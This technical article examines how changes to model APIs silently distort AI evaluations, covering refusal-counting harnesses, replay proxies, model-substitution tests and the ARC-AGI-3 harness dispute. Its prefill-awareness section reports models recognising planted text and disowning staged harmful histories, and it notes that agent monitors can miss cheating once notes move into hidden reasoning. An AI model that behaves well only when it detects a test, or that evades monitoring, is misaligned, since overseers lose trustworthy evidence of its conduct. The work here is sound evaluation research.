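| Biology safety classifier added | Success, with a refusal in place of an answer | Answers that the classifier blocks |

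Evaluators could turn thinking off on Opus 5 at effort levels up to high, but Opus 5.5 rejects the same request. Deleting the setting fixes the error, but the test then measures the model with thinking on, so its score is no longer comparable to the old one.

Some harnesses collect answers by offering a tool called, say, "submit_answer" and requiring the model to call it. Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force a tool call and accepts only those that make tool calls optional or forbid them. Anthropic suggests explaining in the prompt when to use the tool and turning on a strict mode, which makes any call follow the schema. The model may still answer in ordinary text, however, and a harness that checks only tool calls would miss that answer.

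A harness normally sends the whole conversation back with each request, including the thinking blocks. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that each block's signature field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form and lets the API verify that Claude generated the block. For Opus 5.5, the API also checks whether the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed since the model produced the block.

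If a request replays a thinking block after such a change and leaves `thinking.block_binding.prefix_mismatch_behavior` unset, the result depends on the age of the account. Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, 00:00 UTC, get a 400 error. Older accounts get the error only if the request sets the field to "error". The same harness, run on the same model on the same day, can therefore stop for an evaluator with a newer account but keep running for one with an older account.

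Many harnesses edit conversations, for example by shortening old messages to save space or changing the tool list during a run. A researcher may also alter one earlier message to see whether the model's later decision changes. An evaluator can keep such a run going by setting the field to "drop_block", but according to Anthropic, the API then removes the affected block and every thinking block after it, so the model continues without that reasoning. For Fable 5.2, a later model, the API applies the check to each request and returns the error by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

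### Opus 5.5 changes that leave the test running

Anthropic ended a faster, more expensive mode for Opus 4.6 in June and for Opus 4.7 in July. Requests for that mode then ran at normal speed on Opus 4.6 but failed with an error on Opus 4.7. The error is more annoying for a customer but much safer for an evaluator running a test with a time limit, because an unnoticed slowdown could change the results.

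Lost reasoning is the hardest of the silent changes to notice. Opus 5.5 can read thinking blocks from Opus 5 and from earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but not from the company's Fable or Mythos models. If a router or a fallback moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API removes Fable's blocks before passing the conversation to Opus. The request still succeeds, and the response lists the removed blocks only if the request included a special beta header. On long tasks that build on earlier reasoning, such as the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, losing those blocks could lower a score without any sign in the visible conversation.

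With Fable 5.2, thinking blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If an outside evaluator checks a developer's results by replaying the complete transcript from an unlinked account, Anthropic drops the reasoning but the request still succeeds. The evaluator then studies how the model continues without its earlier reasoning, even though both have the same transcript file.

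The change in where text between tool calls appears mainly affects people who monitor agents. Opus 5 wrote short notes such as "the tests fail, so I will check the configuration" as ordinary text, but Opus 5.5 puts them in thinking blocks, which are empty at the default display setting. A monitor that searches these notes for signs of cheating would find none, and evaluators could report that as good behaviour.

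The effort setting controls how much the model thinks, from low through medium, high and xhigh to max. Requests that omit it run at high on Opus 5 but at medium on Opus 5.5, so comparing the two at their defaults changes both the model and the effort. On Fable 5.2 the default is high again. The default can also differ between products. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives xhigh as the default for Opus 4.7 in that tool.

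Setting effort to "high" in every request helps, but it doesn't make runs of different models equivalent. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at xhigh and max. Since May, the API has reported how many tokens a model used for thinking. An evaluator can run each model at several effort levels and compare results where the models used similar numbers of thinking tokens, which is more informative than comparing them at the same effort level.

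Software that sits between a test and the model can also change what a setting does. LiteLLM is a gateway that connects programs to many providers. Its *Day 0 Support* instructions explain that for Opus 4.6, every value of LiteLLM's "reasoning_effort" setting maps to the same thinking mode, and they direct users to a separate effort field to control depth. An evaluator who changed only "reasoning_effort" should check the thinking-token counts before describing the runs as low and high effort.

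### A refusal test before and after

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests to count how many it refuses. The harness turns thinking off and records a refusal whenever the first block of a reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". If the first block has no text, the harness substitutes an empty string, a fallback its author added long ago to prevent crashes.

In this hypothetical example, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would each refuse 80 of the 100 requests. On Opus 5, every refusal is text containing a listed phrase, so the harness reports 80%. On Opus 5.5, all 100 requests fail at first because they turn thinking off. The evaluator deletes that setting and reruns the test.

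This time a safety classifier blocks 30 requests before the model writes anything. For these, the API returns HTTP 200, the code for success, with a stop reason of "refusal" and a field that names the policy area. The model itself declines another 50. Forty of those replies begin with an empty thinking block, and the other ten begin with text. Five of the 50 refusals use wording that isn't on the list, including one of the ten that begin with text.

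| Harness | Refusals counted out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original, on Opus 5 | 80 |
| Thinking setting deleted, on Opus 5.5 | 9 |
| Also selects text blocks by type | 45 |
| Also reads the stop reason | 75 |
| Also has a judge read the remaining replies | 80 |

A fall from 80% to 9% would look like a collapse in safety. The same fault would look like a large improvement in a test of needless refusals, where a lower figure is better. The half-repaired harnesses are more dangerous because their results, 45% and 75%, are believable.

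The evaluator should report the 30 classifier refusals separately from the 50 the model wrote, since the classifier and the model's own training are different safeguards. The harness should set effort and thinking display explicitly. If the test has several turns, the harness should also send the beta header and save the `input_transformations` list, which records what the API dropped. Opus 5 accepts thinking too, so the evaluator can rerun it with thinking on, at a stated effort level, to make the old score more comparable with the new one.

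### Whether models notice planted replies

Prefill had a weakness as a test method even where providers still allowed it, because a model may notice that it didn't write the prefilled text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from UK AISI, measured how often models notice.

The researchers needed planted text that a model would have no moral reason to reject, so they used harmless preferences, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after deduplication. The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which that model always chose the same option. Then they planted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. Some planted text supported the model's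 usual choice and some opposed it. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the experiment.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models detected and resisted planted text. A model detected the text if, when asked afterwards, it answered that the text was not its own. It resisted if it moved away from the planted position, whether or not it reported anything odd. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the texts that argued against its preference, depending on where they were planted, and it never incorrectly flagged its own replies as planted. With the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of the planted reasoning.

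Resistance is weaker evidence that a model has noticed anything. Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the planted reasoning that opposed its preference, but it may simply have returned to the option it preferred. Depending on the model, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the planted reasoning opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (r = 0.08). Having another model rephrase the planted reasoning made Anthropic's models detect it more often but had little consistent effect on resistance.

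Warning models about prefill raised detection in the study, but it also led them to disown more of their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used a system prompt that put the chance of prefill at 50% and listed signs to look for. Detection rates from such a set-up measure how well a model detects prefill when prompted to look for it, and they probably overstate what it would notice in an ordinary test.

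In tests closer to real safety evaluations, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted histories in which it had supposedly taken seriously harmful actions. This figure has no control, because researchers can't easily get the model to produce such a history itself, so it's possible that the model would also deny harmful actions it had really taken. The result is still a serious concern, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a staged situation may not behave well in a real one.

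Some of the clues that a model hadn't written a message came from the test software. When Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it inserted tags that appeared only in the raw API requests. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

A separate experiment replaced replies in ordinary conversations, so that all 14 models saw the same material. Opus 4.6 was the best at telling originals from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rank a random replacement as more suspicious than a random original 80% of the time. But when asked only to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned a replaced reply. The absence of such remarks in a transcript therefore doesn't show that the model was unaware of the replacement.

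These experiments also show that much of the problem remains after the end of prefill. Researchers can still insert a complete earlier reply as long as the conversation ends with a user's message. They can't add matching thinking blocks because they can't produce a valid signature, and the missing reasoning could be a clue that the reply was inserted. Outside researchers have also lost a way to study the problem, since the preference experiment required models that accept prefill. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness themselves before release.

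### What providers gain and evaluators lose

Providers have good reasons to restrict their interfaces. An attacker can use prefill to start a harmful answer and let the model finish it, and Wang and colleagues cite research that found this weakness in leading and open models. Signatures stop a customer from passing off invented reasoning as Claude's. Hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy, and Anthropic has a refusal category for requests that break its terms on reverse engineering or duplicating model outputs. Leaving out the reasoning text also speeds up replies. Unedited conversations let the API reuse cached prompts, which Anthropic says lowers cost and response time.

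These reasons justify the restrictions better than they justify dropping reasoning without notice. Neither security nor caching requires the API to report dropped reasoning only to customers who send a beta header. A customer running a chatbot may prefer a slightly worse answer over a failed request, so the quiet default makes sense for most of Anthropic's business. Evaluators need the opposite behavior, and for now they have to turn it on themselves.

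Evaluators can't recover everything by changing settings. Without readable reasoning, they have a harder time finding out whether a model solved a problem or guessed, or whether it suspected a test. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes how McCanna opened the logs of Anthropic's coding tool to read the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature and no text. Evaluators can request a summary, but it may omit the sentence they are looking for.

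Comparing results with older models also gets harder once the provider retires them. Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and ordinary requests to both now return errors, though researchers can apply for continued access. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a score change comes from the interface should run the old model under the new configuration while it is still available.

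Accidents can have the same effect as planned changes. On 23 January 2026, the API began rejecting some valid thinking blocks when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between platforms until the company fixed the fault. Even after the fix, replies from an eight-hour window could cause errors on another platform, so an evaluator who saved transcripts that morning might have run into the problem much later.

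Other providers impose only some of the same restrictions. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning it returns for reuse, but it still offers token probabilities. GPT-5.5 has a verbosity setting that defaults to medium, so if a test omits the setting, the length of the replies depends on that default. Prefill also remains available elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that accepted it. A harness built around one company's restrictions may therefore fail to use controls that another still provides.

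## Deliberate variation: the example of internet protocols

Evaluators usually find out that a harness depended on some detail of an API when the provider changes that detail. Engineers who maintain internet protocols ran into the same problem years earlier, and some now vary such details on purpose so that software relying on them fails while it is still easy to fix.

### How TLS became hard to extend

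TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The browser, or client, opens with a message called ClientHello, which lists what it supports, such as encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions). The server picks from these lists. Servers must ignore any value they don't recognise, so a new browser can offer a new method to an old server, which will choose one it knows.

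Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, explains how this goes wrong. A programmer may write a server that rejects the whole connection when a list contains an unknown value. The server works with every browser as long as no client sends such a value, so nobody notices the mistake and it can spread. When browsers later offer a new value, their connections to these servers fail.

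This happened with the TLS version number. Up to TLS 1.2, the client stated the highest version it supported, and the server answered with the highest version they both supported. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes the design as sound but reports that clients couldn't announce a new version without breaking a significant share of connections. Faults in servers and in middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that handle traffic between client and server, caused these failures. The designers of TLS 1.3 had to replace the scheme with a different way of choosing the version.

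Thomson and Pauly found that the mechanisms nobody uses fail most often. One TLS extension lets a browser name the site it is connecting to. Its designers allowed for several types of name, but only one type, the domain name, ever became standard. Software now handles the extension so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding a second type. Email has had much less trouble because people keep inventing new fields for the header at the start of a message, so every mail program regularly receives fields it doesn't recognize and has to skip them.

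An extension mechanism is hard to repair once it has stopped working. Some servers in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, failed when they received requests that used its extension mechanism. Other software worked around these failures by repeating the request without the extension. Operators eventually agreed to remove the workaround on a shared date, called a "flag day". This took a great deal of coordination, and most clients could no longer reach the few servers that were still faulty.

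### How GREASE works

GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility) constantly exposes servers to unknown values, so that a faulty server fails long before a real extension is introduced.

The specification reserves values that will never have a meaning, including 16 for cipher suites (0A0A, 1A1A, 2A2A and so on up to FAFA). These are spread thinly over the available numbers, so developers are less tempted to write a special rule for them. The client picks one or more at random and adds them to its lists. A client that supports suites X and Y, for example, might offer X, 5A5A and Y.

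The server must ignore 5A5A, as it would any other unknown value, and choose between X and Y. If the server selects 5A5A, the client must end the connection. Correct software needs no new code to read these messages, because TLS already required both behaviours. A faulty server fails as soon as its programmers test it with such a client, before other people install it.

This only works if somebody sees the failure, and automatic retries can hide it. Suppose a server fails only when the fake value comes first in the list, and a browser puts it first in a random quarter of its connections. If the browser retries twice, the user sees an error only when all three attempts fail, which happens in (1/4)³ of cases, or about 1.6%, and will probably blame the network. If the browser keeps the value in one position for a whole software release, a release that puts it first will fail on that server every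 time. Benjamin recommends a balance between the two, since a fixed position exposes bugs more reliably but covers fewer cases. He also advises against retrying without the fake values, because the faulty server would then appear to work.

### The limits of fake values

*Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pardue, Pauly and Thaler, 2026), a draft for the Internet Architecture Board, describes how programmers can accidentally defeat greasing. In its example, a field can have the values 1 to 4, and the protocol reserves 13 and 42 as fake values. In one situation, 1 and 2 are valid while 3 and 4 are errors. A programmer accepts 1 and 2 and rejects everything else. When a 13 arrives and the program fails, the programmer adds a rule to ignore 13 and 42. The failures stop, but the program will still reject a 5 if a later version of the protocol introduces one.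 The correct code accepts 1 and 2, rejects 3 and 4, and ignores anything else.

Greasing tests only the reserved values, even if programmers write no special rules for them. If these fake values are rare, the failures they cause are hard to notice among other errors, but if they are sent constantly, programmers are more likely to write special rules for them.

A fake value also doesn't do what a real extension would do. New keys designed to resist quantum computers made the ClientHello message too long for a single network packet. Many servers and middleboxes mishandled a message split across two packets, although the standard allowed it. A short fake value in a list would not have revealed this. Pardue and colleagues suggest that senders could have found the bugs earlier by splitting ordinary messages on purpose, a practice they call variability. Thomson and Pauly likewise describe greasing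 as superficial. They say it has revealed problems in TLS in some cases, but that nobody has proven its effectiveness more generally.

People who start greasing an established system also tend to get blamed for the failures this exposes, even though the fault is someone else's. Pardue and colleagues therefore recommend starting early in a protocol's life, or with a new version that requires everyone to update their software anyway.

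The programming language Go varies real behaviour instead of adding fake values. A map in Go is a table of keys and values, with no guaranteed order for looping through it. Before Go 1 was released in 2012, the order differed between types of computer, so a test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. Go 1 made the order unpredictable, even when a program repeats the same loop over the same map. According to the release notes for Go 1.3, a new implementation in Go 1.1 left out the randomisation for maps of eight or fewer entries, and people wrote programs that relied on the order of small maps. Go 1.3 restored the random order in 2014 to expose these bugs.

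### What model providers already vary

Model providers reserve the right to change many details that a harness might rely on. OpenAI's *API Overview* counts several changes as backwards-compatible, meaning that correct client software should survive them. They include new properties in a response, a different order of properties, a new length or format for identifiers, and new types of streaming event. (In streaming, the API sends a reply in small pieces, called events, while the model is still writing.)

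Anthropic's *API versions* explains that each request has to name a dated version of the interface. Within a version, Anthropic preserves the existing input and output parameters but may add outputs and event types or change the conditions for some errors. For evaluators, this promise is limited because it doesn't guarantee that every model accepts every value of a parameter. For example, Opus 4.7 already rejected non-default temperatures under the old version. The version dated 21 October 2026 removes temperature, top_p and top_k, and a request that includes any of them gets an error on every model.

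A provider could use these freedoms routinely, as Go does when it randomises the order of map iteration. It could shuffle properties, add optional fields, change the format of identifiers and split streamed text at different points, all without changing the documented behaviour.

Some variation of this kind exists, though for other reasons. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for its Java library, describes a field called "obfuscation" that adds random characters to streamed events by default. The field evens out the size of the events, because encryption hides a reply's text but not the length of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can use such patterns to pick out conversations on a chosen subject. The study assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. For 17 of the 28 models tested, the attack could find 5% to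 20% of the targets without a false alarm. Random padding reduced the risk but did not remove it. Cloudflare, which also serves models, adds a property called "p" with random text of varying length for the same purpose.

Padding has a side effect similar to greasing, since a harness that rejects unknown fields would have failed when the padding field first appeared. But the field is always named "obfuscation", so a programmer can add a rule for that name and still have a harness that rejects the next new field, like the program that ignores only 13 and 42. Customers can also turn OpenAI's padding off.

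Anthropic's API comes closer to the purpose of GREASE. *Streaming messages* tells programmers to expect any number of "ping" events, which carry no content, and to handle unknown event types gracefully. It also describes how the API streams the inputs for a tool, such as a city and a date. Current models produce each input whole, but the API cuts it into fragments so that the format can support finer streaming in future models. Client software therefore has to join fragments correctly even before models produce inputs in smaller pieces.

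None of the three companies says it made these choices to help evaluators, and their documentation gives no sign that any of them has varied a model interface for testing.

A provider also has reasons not to do this. *Intentional instability* (2025), an essay on deliberately changing whatever a specification leaves open, concedes that the technique can be very hostile to users, who often have good reasons for depending on a detail. It describes the technique as more useful for testing and for finding out which details matter enough to become part of the contract. If many evaluators complained that they needed a certain field, for example, the provider could promise to keep it. A provider could also offer a varied endpoint just for testing, so that its other customers would not be affected. Evaluators can also introduce much of this variation themselves.

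### A replay proxy that evaluators can run alone

A proxy is a program that passes messages between two other programs. An evaluator can build one that records every reply from the model during a normal run, then replays them to the harness with changes. Programmers already keep such recordings as test data. One file, *complex_object_streaming.yaml*, records a request to GPT-5 for structured facts about *The Lord of the Rings*. The table shows six changes the proxy could make.

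| Change to the recorded reply | What has to stay the same | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the properties of an object | Order of items in lists | Code that finds a field by its position |
| Add a field with a random name | All existing fields | Parser that rejects unknown fields |
| Lengthen the identifiers | Link between a tool call and its result | Code that expects a fixed length |
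| Cut the streamed text at new points | The text once it is joined | Scorer that searches each piece separately |
| Insert pings and an unknown event type | Order of the original events | Code that expects text in every event |
| Remove an optional field | All required fields | Crash, or a zero, when the field is missing |

The evaluator should check each change against the provider's documentation, because a harness isn't faulty if it fails on a change the provider has ruled out.

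Suppose the evaluator has recorded 500 replies, of which the harness marked 400 correct. The evaluator first replays them unaltered, and all 500 verdicts stay the same. If any had changed, the harness would contain randomness, which the evaluator would have to remove before going on.

The proxy then cuts the streamed text at new points, and 12 verdicts change from correct to wrong, lowering the score from 80% to 77.6%. In those replies, "Answer:" and "B" now arrive in separate pieces, but the scorer looks for both in the same piece. Between two live runs, a drop of this size could easily be noise, because the standard error on 500 questions is 1.8 points. In a replay the model's text is identical, so even one changed verdict reveals a fault in the harness. The evaluator should compare the verdicts one by one, since opposite changes can cancel out in the overall score.

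The experience with TLS suggests some rules for using the proxy. It should draw new field names at random in each run, so that nobody writes special-case code for them. It should save the random seed so the evaluator can repeat a failure exactly. The evaluator should also turn off automatic retries and any code that records an error as a wrong answer.

Repairing a harness correctly matters as much as testing it, because a harness that ignored everything odd could lose real answers. *claude-api 0.5.0*, an independent programming library for Anthropic's API, keeps blocks and events of an unknown type as raw data but raises an error if a known type is malformed. The correct code in the example with 13 and 42 follows the same logic.

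Agent tests need more care, because each reply from the model leads to a new request. A recorded second reply makes sense only if the harness sends the same second request as in the original run. The proxy should compare every request with the recorded one, allowing for changed identifiers, and stop at the first difference. That difference is a result, since it shows that changing the reply's format altered what the harness would have sent to the model. The tools' outputs must also come from recordings. If a judge model grades the replies, the proxy can reuse its recorded verdicts as long as the harness sends it identical text. The whole test then needs no new calls to any model.

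### What a passed replay test shows

A pass shows that the changes did not alter the harness's verdicts on these replies. If the 500 replies are a random sample and no verdict changes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the same changes, applied the same way by the proxy, would alter the verdict on fewer than 0.6% of similar replies. (If the true share were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no changed verdict in 500 replies would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%.) A new model may write quite different replies, so the evaluator should record a fresh set for each model.

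The verdicts can also be consistently wrong. A scorer that always takes the first capital letter makes the same mistakes no matter how the proxy cuts the text, so finding them still requires a second scorer or a human reader.

The proxy tests only how the harness reads replies. It accepts whatever the harness sends, so it wouldn't catch a request that turns thinking off, which Opus 5.5 rejects with an error. It also can't show what happens when a provider lowers the default effort or drops earlier reasoning, because those changes affect what the model writes. It could have caught the harness that looked for refusals only in the first block of a reply, if the evaluator had thought to insert an empty thinking block. When a change causes trouble, evaluators can add it to the proxy's list so that the same fault doesn't return unnoticed.

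### Variation that reaches the model

The comparison with TLS fails in one important way. A correct server ignores a fake cipher suite, and the connection proceeds as if the client had never sent it. A language model has no such rule, so any text in its input, even a meaningless random string, can affect what it writes.

Thomson and Pauly define greasing as using a protocol's extension points without changing how the two sides behave, except to encourage them to tolerate new values. Shuffling the properties of a reply on its way to the harness fits this definition, but shuffling the tools in a request doesn't, because their order can change which tool the model calls. Evaluators can still vary the model's input, but they should treat that variation as a source of error to measure, as they do with random prompt formats.

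It isn't always obvious whether a detail of the interface affects what the model reads. In a conversation with several turns, the harness sends earlier replies back to the API, including the identifiers of tool calls. If the provider includes those identifiers in the text the model reads, changing their format changes the model's input. The provider can prevent this by removing its variations before the request reaches the model, but an outside evaluator can't check whether it does. This is a good reason to begin with recorded replies, which involve no model.

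### Testing for an undisclosed change of model

Constant variation might also help a provider replace a model with a cheaper one without evaluators noticing, because replies would already look a little different every day. Statistical tests can detect such a replacement from the text of the replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing*. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference, such as a copy of the model run from its published weights. Because models choose words partly at random, two replies can differ even if the models are identical, so the test asks whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

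MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent replies from the API, y and y′ are independent replies from the reference, and E is an average. The function k measures how similar two replies are. If the two sources have the same distribution, replies are as similar across the sources as within them, and the result is zero.

For the question about atmospheric gases, let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Suppose the API answers "nitrogen" 90% of the time and "oxygen" 10%, while the reference answers "nitrogen" 70% of the time and "oxygen" 30%. Two replies from the API match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the reference match with probability 0.58, and a reply from the API matches one from the reference with probability 0.66. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

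With a limited number of replies, chance also produces values above zero. The evaluator therefore pools the replies, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If only 1% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power was 77.4% across a range of alterations). They applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that were distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. A difference doesn't prove deception, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up differently by mistake.

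Nobody outside the company has reference weights for a closed model, so an evaluator can only compare today's replies with a sample saved earlier. The comparison may detect a change since then, but it can't show that the earlier sample came from the advertised model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use token probabilities instead of whole replies. They request a single token of output many times and test whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. This costs far less, and they report that it can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but it works only where the provider returns probabilities. It may also detect changes in the provider's software or hardware that don't affect benchmark scores, so evaluators who find a shift should rerun part of the benchmark before discarding old results.

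Shuffled fields, new identifiers and padding don't weaken either test, because the evaluator removes them before comparing the text or the probabilities. They would interfere with cruder methods, such as looking for signs of a different model in the speed of a reply or the size of the pieces it arrives in. Random changes to a hidden system prompt would be a much bigger problem, because they alter the text. A provider that varies its interface should not vary the system prompt or anything else that alters the text.

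The provider could also declare what it varies by including in each reply the exact model version and a number identifying the variation applied. The evaluator could then log both and reverse the variation. OpenAI has offered a related field, `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the configuration behind a reply and helps customers notice when it changes. However, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the field as deprecated, along with the seed setting that was meant to make replies more repeatable. A declared version is only the provider's claim, but an evaluator can check it by comparing new replies with saved ones.

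## One benchmark, two harnesses: ARC-AGI-3

In a test with many steps, what the harness carries over between steps affects what the model does next. In 2026, this was the subject of a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and each level combines the rules of earlier levels into a harder puzzle. *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones for a competition. ARC Prize computes its official scores on the semi-private games. It doesn't publish these games, but providers' systems process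 them during a test.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a person who needs 10 actions and a model that needs 100. The model scores 1% because the benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores only 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. A harness that slows a model's learning can therefore lower its score sharply even if the model still finishes every level.

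ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness plain. It sends the model the current frame as text and accepts an action either by name in prose or as JSON. If the JSON is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. All models get the same system prompt and no custom software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a system for one task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

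### Reasoning lost between moves

Two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in early ARC-AGI-3 results. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how they failed, using 160 replays and reasoning traces. In July, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8%. OpenAI examined that model's attempts itself and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), attributes much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

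After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and any short notes in its replies. The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

Suppose a model presses a switch on move 12 and works out in its private reasoning that each press rotates a bridge a quarter turn. Its visible reply contains only the action and the note "press again". On move 13, it sees the frames, the action and the note, but it has to work out the rule again. Later it loses the frames too. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character or more per cell, at most 42 frames fit within the limit. Attempts often run much longer than that. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, spent about 490 actions on a single level.

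OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces for developers. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can build on it at the next move. The harness only has to pass on the previous response's identifier. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, which can preserve the rule about the bridge after the frames that revealed it are gone.

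On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings. With the settings, it also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

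The gain is large, but the scoring rule magnifies it. If Sol had completed the same levels both times, using 41% fewer actions on each would have been enough to raise its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The figures also combine the effects of the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters, which it says makes little difference because the grids take about one token per character. The main weakness is that OpenAI was testing its own model and the result suited it.

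### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

Chollet accepted much of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings open to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons are less even when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

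When OpenAI launched its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the plain set-up the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features the provider designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows the results on the semi-private games.

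| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

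Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Retained reasoning alone is unlikely to explain that result, because a model that does no private reasoning has little to retain. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, probably accounts for much of the gap.

Oddly, Astra also scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as at low effort. With private reasoning turned off, the model may have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done the same reasoning in private, which the harness discards. This is a guess, since ARC Prize offers no explanation and runs each test only once. If it is right, the Standard score depends partly on whether a model reasons in its visible reply or in private.

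Single runs also make the small differences in the adapter column hard to interpret. All six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the benchmark no longer separates the effort levels when Astra uses the adapter. Costs still differ, and the adapter was cheaper at every level. ARC Prize also found that adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. This comparison leaves out the games that Astra could solve only with the adapter.

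### Whether the Standard harness changed

Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% are comparable only if ARC Prize used the same plain harness in July and September. It had changed the system prompt shortly before those tests. ARC Prize explained in a thread of 1 June, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, whereas other models also wrote down their thoughts. The old prompt had only implied that context would carry forward, and the new one stated it. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

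ARC Prize said it would use the new prompt from then on, so the prompt should apply to both Sol and Astra. The September post mentions no later change, and its description of the Standard harness fits what OpenAI observed in July. The harness was therefore probably the same, and readers can check the history of its public code to be sure. The label is new, however. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* names both harnesses in its September version, while the July version, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, names neither.

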